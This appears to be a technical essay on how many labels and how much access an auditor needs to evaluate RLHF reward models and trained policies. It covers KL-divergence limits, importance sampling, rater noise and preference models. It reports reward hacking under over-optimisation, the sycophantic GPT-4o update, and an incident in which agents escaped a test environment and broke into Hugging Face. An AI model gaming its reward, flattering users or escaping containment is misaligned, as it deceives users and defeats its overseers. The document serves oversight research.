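An auditor who has queried 10% of each group still faces a possible difference of 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. Only the number of queries in each group matters, so no method of choosing them can beat random sampling. Similar reasoning applies to a reward model's agreement rate. If the replacement can order every pair outside the audit in any way, the range of possible rates has a width of 1 minus the share of pairs audited. With 5,000 pairs audited out of a billion, the rate could be almost anything from 0% to 100%.

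The model's size matters here, unlike when the model stays fixed, because a simple model has little room to change its other answers while keeping the audited ones. Godinot and colleagues confirmed this on three datasets about students, criminal defendants and incomes, auditing 10% of each. On two of them, the most flexible models, built from decision trees, allowed a difference of almost 2. Linear models allowed very little on the two larger datasets. The experiments did not include language models, but large neural networks are flexible enough to raise the same concern.

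The theorem describes what a determined company could do rather than what companies usually do. If an auditor can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights during the audit and later compare it with the model in use, they can easily rule out the switch without any labels.

Goyal and colleagues simulated a cruder trick, swapping the model's answers, with 1,500 small classifiers. An auditor who saw only yes or no did no better than chance (0.5 on the same scale as for lies), regardless of the number of queries. Seeing the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, and seeing the hidden layers added another 0.11 in total. A reward model's output is already a raw score, so its auditor starts with more than yes-or-no access.

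### What laws and agreements provide for

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies mostly decide what outsiders see. That changed little even after a serious incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the research organisation METR published their report. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information.

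Companies worry about leaks of trade secrets and weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or hosting the auditors in secure rooms on site, as countries do for nuclear inspectors.

Illinois has gone furthest towards a legal duty. Its Senate Bill 315 became law in July 2026. From January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), large developers of frontier models must hire an independent auditor every year. The act also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

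The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the auditor checks compliance with the act's section on frontier AI frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly defines these frameworks as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The audit would therefore cover a reward model only if the model mattered to those protocols. An auditor could probably check most of the protocols without collecting any comparisons.

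California's bill on registering AI auditors became law in September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An earlier draft would have enrolled auditors through a state agency and set minimum standards for audits that other state laws require (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). Enrolment helps a company find an auditor, but it doesn't determine how much evidence the auditor should collect.

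Article 92 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A reward model is normally a component of training, not a general-purpose model in its own right, so it is unclear how far this power would apply to one. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models are asked to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, as Charnock and colleagues report. The word "appropriate" leaves the amount to negotiation. To make it more definite, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

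Some companies have begun to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Goyal and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. They describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of auditors who see less but are more independent. An embedded evaluator could ask for the reward model, both policies and the training records together, which most of the methods above require.

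### Finding faults and counting them

The main objection to this view is that access lets an auditor find faults but not estimate how often they occur. Suppose an auditor searches through the weights and finds a fluent answer that recommends bleach for wool and scores higher than every correct answer. This proves that the reward model has a fault. The deployed model will almost never give that exact answer, but it may give the same advice in thousands of other wordings. To find out how often it does, the auditor needs a random sample of its answers and someone to judge them.

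An auditor who trains a detector on the model's internal states may still have to do that work. Suppose 1% of responses are faulty, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 5.9% of all responses, nearly six times the true fault rate. To correct for this, the auditor has to know the false-alarm rate precisely. Measuring it to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 labelled harmless responses, whereas labelling 1,500 random responses would measure the fault rate directly with the same margin. A detector can still reduce the number of labels needed if people check what it flags along with a sample of the rest.

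A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Even with the best tool, the agent in the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues missed 42% of the hidden behaviours. If an auditor thought there was a 50% chance that a model had such a behaviour, and ran an equally good search that never raised a false alarm, finding nothing should lower that probability only to about 30%. This estimate is optimistic, because the agent needed only one correct guess in ten and did not have to know which one it was.

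In simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues, access added little to estimates of averages. Full access reduced the error in the estimated gap between two groups' average predictions by 0.01 to 0.03. Going from the fewest queries to the most reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own model was reasonably large. The classifiers were small and had only five input features, but a deployed policy's value is also a difference between two averages. Once an auditor can sample from both policies, the precision of the estimated difference depends mainly on how many responses people judge.

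## Whether the comparisons cover what the deployed model does

Auditors often have to rely on existing comparisons of responses from an earlier model or from somebody else's. How useful these comparisons are depends on how far training has moved the deployed policy from those responses. A few thousand old comparisons can be very informative if the distance is usually small, but they may be nearly worthless for estimating policy value if it is usually large.

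### Distance under best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection returns one of N draws from the reference policy, so it can make no response more than N times as likely as it was under that policy. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, a bound that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) adopts from earlier work.

| N | Largest possible increase in a response's probability | KL limit (nats) | exp(KL) |
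|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 16 times | 1.84 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 64 times | 3.17 | 24 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 times | 5.93 | 377 |
| 8,192 | 8,192 times | 8.01 | 3,010 |

The limit in the second column also applies to failures. Suppose an auditor judges 2,995 random responses from the reference policy, finds no dangerous ones, and concludes at 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% are dangerous. The rate under best-of-64 is then below 6.4%, however badly the reward model scores dangerous responses. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the auditor would have to find no dangerous responses among about 192,000 from the reference policy, or among 2,995 selected by best-of-64.

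Training has no comparable limit. In the earlier example with one rare bad response, optimising at β = 1 made that response about 960 times as common.

### The cost of reusing old samples

An auditor can still estimate averages for the deployed policy by reweighting the reference policy's responses, a method called importance sampling. Each response's weight is its probability under the deployed policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that roughly exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates.

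When responses are long, a typical response from the deployed policy has a log ratio close to the KL divergence, so it is about exp(KL) times as likely under the deployed policy as under the reference policy. All such responses together have a probability of only about exp(−KL) under the reference policy, so an auditor sampling from that policy has to draw about exp(KL) responses to see one of them.

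The theorem is more precise. Let L be the KL divergence and let the auditor make n = exp(L + t) draws. The expected error is then at most the root-mean-square size of the judged quantity, multiplied by

exp(−t/4) + 2 × √(probability that the log ratio exceeds L + t/2)

With exp(L − t) draws, the weights should average 1 but will probably average much less if t is large compared with the spread of the log ratios. This half of the theorem concerns the worst-case quantity, so some averages may be easier to estimate.

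The threshold is about 24 draws at 3.2 nats, about 22,000 at 10 nats, and about 72 billion at 25 nats. A precise estimate can take many more. Reducing the first term of the error to 0.1 takes 10,000 times as many draws as the threshold, although Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their bounds may not be tight.

The threshold is also approximate. If the log ratios of the deployed policy's responses are normally distributed, their standard deviation is √(2 × KL), or about 7 at 25 nats, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 60 million to 80 trillion draws. A calculation based on variance would put it even higher, at about exp(50). *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between the two kinds of estimate has no upper limit.

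The rule can give too few draws when the KL divergence is small. In the wool example at β = 0.5, the KL divergence is 1.97 nats, so the rule gives exp(1.97), or about 7 draws. But seven draws from the reference policy have only a 7% chance of including the advice to use bleach. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate result for estimating the frequency of one kind of response, which uses the KL divergence of the deployed policy restricted to that kind. For the bleach advice, that divergence is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, so the threshold is 100 draws.

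### How far training moves a model

Theorists often have in mind a figure from 2022. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a chart by Bai and colleagues in which the average probability ratio during training exceeded exp(25). An average ratio that high doesn't mean that the KL divergence was 25 nats, because a few huge ratios can dominate an average. Companies have also long since replaced the models in that chart.

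In more recent experiments, the distance between the original and trained models varies widely. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares two small models before and after training on tasks with checkable answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and Countdown requires it to reach a target number by arithmetic. The table gives the KL divergence after GRPO with a KL penalty, and after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers.

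| Task | Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 2.6 | 1.5 | 61.1 | 47.8 |
| MMLU | 4.1 | 0.4 | 48.4 | 9.2 |
| Countdown | 70.6 | 34.9 | 1,254.7 | 846.6 |

Values in the hundreds make sense only as totals over whole responses. They are averages over the initial model's responses, but importance sampling from old data depends on the average over the trained model's responses, which can be very different. As a rough guide, the GRPO values correspond to at most about 60 draws for IFEval and MMLU, and to more than 10¹⁵ for Countdown.

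How far a KL divergence shows a model has changed depends on whether the figure is an average per token or a total per response. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of language models that reuse the same layers several times, the KL divergence rose from 0.013 to 0.084 during a successful run on GSM8K, but reached only 0.003 in a run on harder maths problems. Training software commonly reports an average per token. If these figures are such averages, 0.084 adds up to about 25 nats over a 300-token response, and 0.003 to about 1. If they are totals per response, even the first model has hardly changed.

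Small changes in next-token probabilities add up over long reasoning. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained to solve maths problems. The next-token probabilities were nearly unchanged at more than 83% of positions after training without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% after a more conservative method. But the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens. In a 10,000-token answer, the total would be 20 nats if 2% of the positions each contributed 0.1 nats, and 170 nats if 17% did.

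Training a model to call other programs as tools can have the same problem. *MUA-RL* (2025) trains models to interact with a user and call tools over an average of 21 to 23 turns, and the KL divergence rose during training. Even 1 nat per turn would total 22 nats over 22 turns, which would put the threshold at about 3.6 billion draws.

Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and tool use, with no KL penalty. When the two methods did about equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had changed the model less. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own responses, which the model already produces with some probability.

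A pass-or-fail reward also limits how far a model needs to move from the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a task with probability q, the closest policy that always solves it has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from the reference. That is 0.7 nats if q is 50% and 4.6 nats if q is 1%. Real training can end up much further away, and there is no such limit when a reward model keeps giving higher scores.

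Developers also differ in how firmly they tie a model to its starting point. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that a well-tuned KL penalty kept the model close to the reference policy, with divergence growing at first and then only slowly. But *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a penalty of only 0.001 on tasks with checkable answers and none in its main results on other tasks. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the penalty. For an agent that operates a computer, *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) penalises distance from the policy that produced the latest training data, because a penalty based on the original model had cancelled out the bonus for using tools.

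Old samples can remain useful after light training on short tasks, but an auditor should not count on reweighting them when tasks involve long reasoning or many turns.

### Rising and falling true reward

In 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues measured how reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. They used a fixed reward model in place of human raters, so they could compute the "true" reward for any response. For best-of-N, they modeled the gain in true reward as d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted numbers. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

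True reward can stop rising early in optimization. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a new way to train reward models, tested best-of-N sampling on 300 prompts, using a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. With several existing training methods, true reward levelled off or fell beyond a KL distance of 2 nats from the original model, which best-of-N reaches with about 19 responses per prompt. With the new method, true reward rose across the whole range tested.

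If average true reward has at most one turning point as the score rises, then true reward under best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. An auditor who saw it rise and then fall would then know that a larger N could only lower it further. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) states its theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. For example, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and responses with score u have an average true reward of 0.366u − 0.5u² + 0.214u³. True reward under best-of-N then rises until N = 4, falls until N is about 60, and rises slightly after that.

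### How much optimisation the training data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how much more. In their model, every possible response has an independent true reward, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy chooses among the relevant responses after seeing M comparisons, and its expected KL divergence from a reference policy that knows nothing about reward is at most K. Its gain in true reward then satisfies

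gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The bound combines a limit on optimisation with a limit on data. K nats of optimisation can raise the mean of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), however much data the policy has. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. The bound holds whether raters are always right or err according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

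| Comparisons M | Useful limit on K if p = 1 | Largest gain if p = 1 | Useful limit on K if p = 0.01 | Largest gain if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 nats | 3.3σ | 1.1 nats | 1.5σ |
| 5,000 | 9.2 nats | 4.3σ | 4.6 nats | 3.0σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2σ | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |

Moving beyond the limit on K cannot increase the largest possible gain. A developer would need about 36 billion comparisons to make 25 nats useful, even if every response were relevant to every prompt.

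Aouad and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If p√(2M) is at least 4, there are a set of comparisons, a reference policy and a reward model for which the optimised policy gains at least a constant times

σ × √(min(K, ln(p√(2M))))

The constant approaches √2 when K and p√(2M) are both large. The paper describes the two bounds as within a factor of √2 of each other, but this holds only if p stays fixed while M becomes very large. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the large-sample lower bound is about 2.0σ and the upper bound is 4.2σ.

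The theorems do not explain why true reward falls, because the reward model in the proof gives each response its expected true reward given the data. Optimising against it further can only raise the expected true reward or leave it unchanged. For true reward to fall, the reward model must have errors that optimisation can exploit.

M is also the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, not the number of labels an auditor collects. An auditor can still use the result as a warning sign. If a company trained its reward model on 300,000 comparisons and moved the policy by 25 nats, the last 12 or so nats could not have raised the upper limit on true reward in this theoretical model. Real reward models may do better because they can generalize from one response to similar ones, which the independence assumption rules out.

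Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then applied best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a fit in √M and 57.1% for a fit in M.

The fit supports slow growth more than it supports the exact formula, because a straight line in ln M explained 99.0% of the variation. Each fit uses only ten trained models. With noisy labels, the formula explained between 94.7% and 96.3%, and ln M did slightly better for the smallest reward model. If the formula continued to hold, increasing the data by another factor of 500, from 300,000 to 150 million comparisons, would add about three-quarters as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did.

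Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset therefore covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000, so part of the benefit of larger datasets may come from more varied prompts rather than more labels.

### Prompts and models that the comparisons leave out

Probability ratios describe how responses to the same prompts change. They don't help with prompts that the comparisons leave out, and neither do more labels on prompts already in the comparisons.

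Long conversations and languages other than English are obvious gaps. Aouad and colleagues used only English prompts that open a conversation, so their results don't show how the reward models would perform in Bengali or on a user's twentieth message. Users also respond to what the model has just written, so a deployed policy changes the later prompts as well as the answers. An auditor who replays old conversations and asks for one new answer keeps everything the previous model wrote before it.

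Comparisons may also come from a different model than the deployed one. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, two Google models from the same family, on 15,000 prompts. With a divergence that large, no feasible number of samples from one model would be enough to estimate results for the other by reweighting.

This may help explain the poor training results that Malik and colleagues sometimes found when the reward model and the language model came from different families. A reward model learns from particular models' responses, and a language model from another family may write quite differently. RewardBench 2 scores were a better guide to best-of-N results than to training results, which fits the idea that the problem grows as the language model's responses move further from those the reward model learned from. But two models from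 the same family can also write very differently, so an auditor should measure the difference instead of relying on the family name.

Successive rounds of training can move a policy far from the original even when each round moves it only a short distance. In the wool example, suppose a company optimises at β = 1, then uses the resulting policy as the reference policy for a second round at β = 1 with the same reward model. This produces the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. The first round moves the policy by 0.27 nats and the second by 0.60, but the final policy is 1.97 nats from the original. A company that reports only the distance within each round would greatly understate the total change.

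### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure at OpenAI shows why coverage involves more than distance. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

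Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations on fixed prompts looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch. None of the tests it used to make that decision measured sycophancy specifically.

The trial with users collected reactions to the updated model's own responses, so a mismatch between those responses and older data cannot explain the trial's favourable result. Users' immediate approval was a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted, and collecting more of it would only have made the estimate of that approval more precise. The fixed evaluations didn't track the behaviour that changed. An audit of the previous reward signals would not have been enough either, because the update changed the mix of signals.

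### Large distances with few labels

Probability ratios can also make coverage look much worse than it is. Two responses may differ in hundreds of words but be equally good, and an auditor who knows which features determine reward can ignore the other differences.

The reduction in labels is easy to calculate when reward is a weighted sum of features that follow a bell curve under the reference policy, and optimisation shifts their means without changing their spread. For pairs drawn from the reference policy, the square of the coverage coefficient equals the KL divergence, so the number of labels needed grows in proportion to it instead of exponentially. If raters split almost evenly, an auditor needs about 27,000 labels to estimate the value of a policy 25 nats from the reference policy with a one-sided margin of 0.1, compared with a threshold of 72 billion draws for importance sampling.

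The saving depends entirely on the assumed form of the reward. At 25 nats, the mean has moved by about 7 standard deviations, to a region where the reference sample contains almost no responses. The auditor has to assume that raters value a given change as much in that region as they do near the old mean. A preference for slightly longer answers, for example, may well not extend to extremely long ones.

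*Sparse but Critical* offers some support for a more moderate view. It found that training mostly moved probability between tokens that were already likely under the original model. It also recovered the trained model's gains by inserting a small share of that model's token choices into the original model's answers. In maths at least, many of the trained model's answers therefore seem to combine familiar steps. A reward model could still misjudge the new combinations.

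If optimisation is light enough, an auditor needs no assumption about features. For any policy, the change in mean true reward is at most

(range of true reward) × √(KL/2)

Aminian and colleagues use this inequality to bound gains, but it bounds losses equally well. At 0.02 nats, mean true reward can fall by at most 10% of its range. At 2 nats, the bound is the whole range, so it doesn't rule out any possible loss.

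### Measuring the distance

An auditor with token probabilities from both models can estimate the KL divergence without raters by averaging the log ratios of responses drawn from the deployed policy. If the divergence is 25 nats and the log ratios are normally distributed, 200 responses give a standard error of about 0.5 nats. An auditor who relies on the company's figure instead has to know whether it is per token or per response, which model's responses it averages over, and which earlier model is the baseline.

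The average divergence can also be small when the policy has changed a lot on a few prompts. If the policy has moved by 100 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the rest, the average is 1 nat. The auditor should therefore calculate the divergence separately for each language, topic and conversation length.

For old samples, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests an effective sample size, which is the number of draws divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. For 1,000 draws, the effective size is 1,000 if the weights are equal and close to 1 if one draw has almost all the weight. The measure fails when the sample misses important responses. In the example with one rare bad response, a sample that doesn't contain it can have an effective size close to its full size. Samples from the deployed policy would reveal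 the problem immediately.

The auditor needs some new labels to test whether the features generalize from the old comparisons to very different responses. They can fit a reward to the old comparisons, use it to predict raters' choices between the deployed policy's responses, and then collect those choices. With about 385 independent comparisons, they can estimate the share of correct predictions to within 5 points. If the fitted reward predicts 70% of choices on old pairs but only 55% on equally difficult new ones, the old comparisons don't cover the new policy well enough.

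Raters can also compare best-of-4 with best-of-16, and best-of-16 with best-of-64, to see whether stronger selection is still improving the answers. This gives an early warning only at short distances from the model being sampled. Best-of-64 reaches a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats, and reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion responses per prompt.

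## Whether the labels measure the true reward

Every label count so far is based on the assumption that a rater's choice is noisy but unbiased evidence of the true reward. An auditor can make up for random mistakes with more labels, but a mistake that many raters share stays in the result however many labels the auditor collects.

### Random mistakes

Suppose raters reverse a fraction η of their choices at random, and the reward model orders a fraction A of pairs correctly. The reward model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

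observed agreement = (1 − η) × A + η × (1 − A) = η + (1 − 2η) × A

When 25% of the labels are wrong (η = 0.25), a perfect reward model agrees with 75% of them and one that is always wrong agrees with 25%. A one-point difference in observed agreement therefore corresponds to a two-point difference in accuracy. To keep the same margin of error on accuracy, the auditor has to halve the margin on observed agreement, which takes four times as many labels. In general, the number of labels required by Hoeffding's formula grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)².

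The auditor can estimate η by having two raters label the same pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on a fraction a = (1 − η)² + η² of the pairs. Rearranging gives (1 − 2η)² = 2a − 1, so the growth factor 1/(1 − 2η)² equals 1/(2a − 1).

| Labels reversed | Agreement between two raters | Growth factor | Labels for ±2 points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 4,612 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 | 7,205 |
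| 20% | 68% | 2.8 | 12,809 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 4 | 18,445 |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 | 28,820 |
| 40% | 52% | 25 | 115,278 |

These counts assume η is known, and estimating it adds error. Suppose the reward model agrees with 70% of labels, and two raters agree with each other on 62.5% of 1,000 pairs. The model's estimated accuracy is then 90%, but the three-point margin of error on the raters' agreement alone gives a range of 86% to 96%.

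Majority votes reduce noise but require more labels in total. With three raters per pair, the share of wrong labels falls from 25% to 15.6%, and the auditor needs only 9,756 pairs. Those pairs require 29,268 labels, compared with 18,445 with one rater per pair. An auditor who only wants an average should use most labels on new pairs and label just enough pairs twice to estimate η.

The correction also fails if raters make most of their mistakes on difficult pairs. Suppose they reverse 5% of labels on the easy half of the pairs and 45% on the hard half, an average of 25%. A reward model that gets every easy pair right and half of the hard ones wrong has an accuracy of 75%. It agrees with 72.5% of the labels, so the correction estimates its accuracy at 95%. If the model instead got half of the easy pairs wrong and every hard pair right, its accuracy would still be 75%, but the estimate would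 be 55%.

Errors on hard pairs may matter less, because raters are nearly indifferent between the two responses. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) counts a reversal as an error only if the human preference is more than a set distance from 50%. An auditor who adopts this definition needs several labels per pair, at least in a subsample.

### How often raters agree

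*TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, reports agreement of nearly 80% between people on 300 samples. At exactly 80%, the growth factor would be 1.7.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases, with a margin of error of about 11 points. They chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called one response much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it slightly better, but this difference could be due to chance.

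Many datasets instead report kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. If raters choose between two responses in shuffled order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa equals 2a − 1, so the growth factor is 1/kappa.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if one label is much more common than the others. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four model judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether sources supported an answer. But they called 86% of answers fully supported, and two judges who used that label at random with the same frequency would agree about 75% of the time. This puts kappa at roughly 0.37, so a reader needs both the agreement rate and kappa.

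Data cleaning can raise either figure. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated responses, reports that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after several quality measures. One measure was to collect up to five ratings and keep the three that agreed most. With yes-or-no labels, at least three of any five match, so this rule would produce perfect agreement even if the labels were random. Ratings from 0 to 4 leave more room for disagreement, but the rule still favours agreement.

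HelpSteer2's kappa also weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons. A weighted kappa falls only a little when two raters prefer different responses but both call the difference slight. The formula 1/kappa doesn't apply to a weighted kappa.

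*Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle text, images and other media, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree. If a reward model agreed with people on 75% of the remaining pairs and 50% of the dropped ones, its overall agreement rate would be about 71%.

Removing the worst raters solves only part of the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's answers varied within a theme, relative to random answers. Most people were more consistent than chance, but their consistency varied continuously, with no separate group of bad raters.

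### Biases that raters share

Suppose that in 10% of pairs, the shorter answer is better but most raters prefer the longer one. A reward model that has learned the same preference agrees with the majority every time, but it picks the better answer only 90% of the time. A reward model that always picks the better answer agrees with the majority 90% of the time. The audit therefore ranks the worse model first. This is a danger if the auditor hires the same kind of raters as the developer did, since the reward model probably learned its preferences from them.

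When such a bias is likely, an auditor can use its probable size to estimate how many labels are worth buying. If the majority is wrong on 5% of pairs, the measured accuracy can be off by up to five points in either direction. Hoeffding's margin shrinks to five points at 738 labels, before any allowance for random mistakes. A much larger sample would mainly reduce that margin without correcting the bias.

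Asking raters for their reasons may not reveal the bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that only 5.9% of written justifications mentioned stylistic factors such as politeness and 1.4% mentioned factors related to flattery, and takes this as a sign that its instructions kept raters focused on substance. But a confident tone can influence people without their noticing, and raters told to ignore style have a reason not to mention it. A better test is to show raters the same content in short and long versions, or to compare their choices with verifiable answers.

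Whether raters' preference for longer responses is an error depends on what the auditor means by true reward. Their choices can be biased if it means what helps users, but not if it means what these raters would choose on the spot.

### Groups that want different things

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets and found that many came from differences in taste. Raters tend to prefer long responses, but individuals often disagreed about the right length. They also disagreed about formatting, and about whether and how a model should refuse a request.

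Suppose 60% of people always want a short answer and 40% always want a long one. A reward model that consistently prefers short answers agrees with 60% of labels, and no other ranking does better. The labels would look the same if everyone were unsure and picked the short answer 60% of the time. In both cases, two different raters agree 52% of the time. Asking the same person twice distinguishes the cases, because people with fixed tastes always repeat their choice, while unsure people repeat it 52% of the time.

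According to *Judging with Confidence* (2025), older statistical methods treat disagreement as noise around one correct label, while more recent work treats it as a reproducible signal about how people differ. Formenti and colleagues write that a 60% preference can mean either that 60% of people prefer a response or that a single decision maker is 60% sure they prefer it. They argue for the second reading, but an auditor who certifies a reward model for the public probably also needs to know about the 40% of people who prefer the other response.

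With three groups, there may be no ranking that most people support. If three equal groups rank three responses J-K-L, K-L-J and L-J-K, from best to worst, then two thirds of people prefer J to K, two thirds prefer K to L, and two thirds prefer L to J. A reward model that scores each response must get at least one of these majorities wrong, so it can agree with at most 55.6% of labels. A model that predicted each pair separately could reach 66.7%.

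### When the Bradley-Terry model fits

The Bradley-Terry formula turns choices into scores by assuming a particular pattern of errors. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to it. Each response has a fixed true reward, each rater adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is the older Thurstone model. Under Bradley-Terry, a pair on which 99% of raters agree has a reward gap 4.6 times as large as one on which 73% agree. Under Thurstone, the gap is 3.8 times as large. The choice of model may therefore change a policy's value, though it does not affect an agreement rate.

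Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the formula can describe the data exactly only if the odds for each pair are a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each response. For three responses, the odds of J over K multiplied by the odds of K over L must therefore equal the odds of J over L. In the example with three groups, the product is 2 × 2 = 4, but the actual odds of J over L are 1 to 2. An auditor can test this condition by collecting many labels on a few sets of three responses.

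If the condition fails, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The scores therefore depend on which pairs the auditor chose. If raters compare only J with K and K with L, the fitted scores predict that 80% of people prefer J to L, but only 33% do.

A good fit to the Bradley-Terry model doesn't prove that the scores reflect what people want. The model always fits perfectly when the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two sources. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. Suppose a developer labels every answer from a strong language model as preferred and every answer from a weak one as rejected. The scores then measure only how much more likely the strong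 model is than the weak one to write a given answer.

Best-of-N data have a similar problem. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* analyses datasets in which the preferred response is the best of N. If the rejected response is an independent draw and no single response is common, the fitted lead of one response over another is

(N − 1) × ln(percentile of the first / percentile of the second)

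For responses at the 90th and 45th percentiles, the lead is 0.7 at N = 2 and 10.4 at N = 16. The order is right in both cases, but the size of the lead depends on how the developer collected the data. In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same N draws, so the formula generally doesn't fit exactly, although the mismatch shrinks as N grows.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues also show what determines the number of comparisons needed to learn a reward. The margin is the true gap between two responses. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons tie all the responses together. For any threshold k, the fitted reward's accuracy on test pairs is at least

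(share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

The complexity term depends on how flexible the class of reward functions is, and it normally shrinks like 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. Under this bound, if the connectivity is halved, an audit needs four times as many comparisons to compensate, and if k is halved, it needs 16 times as many. The bound is conservative. For linear rewards, the results by Zhu and colleagues imply that the number of comparisons needed grows more slowly.

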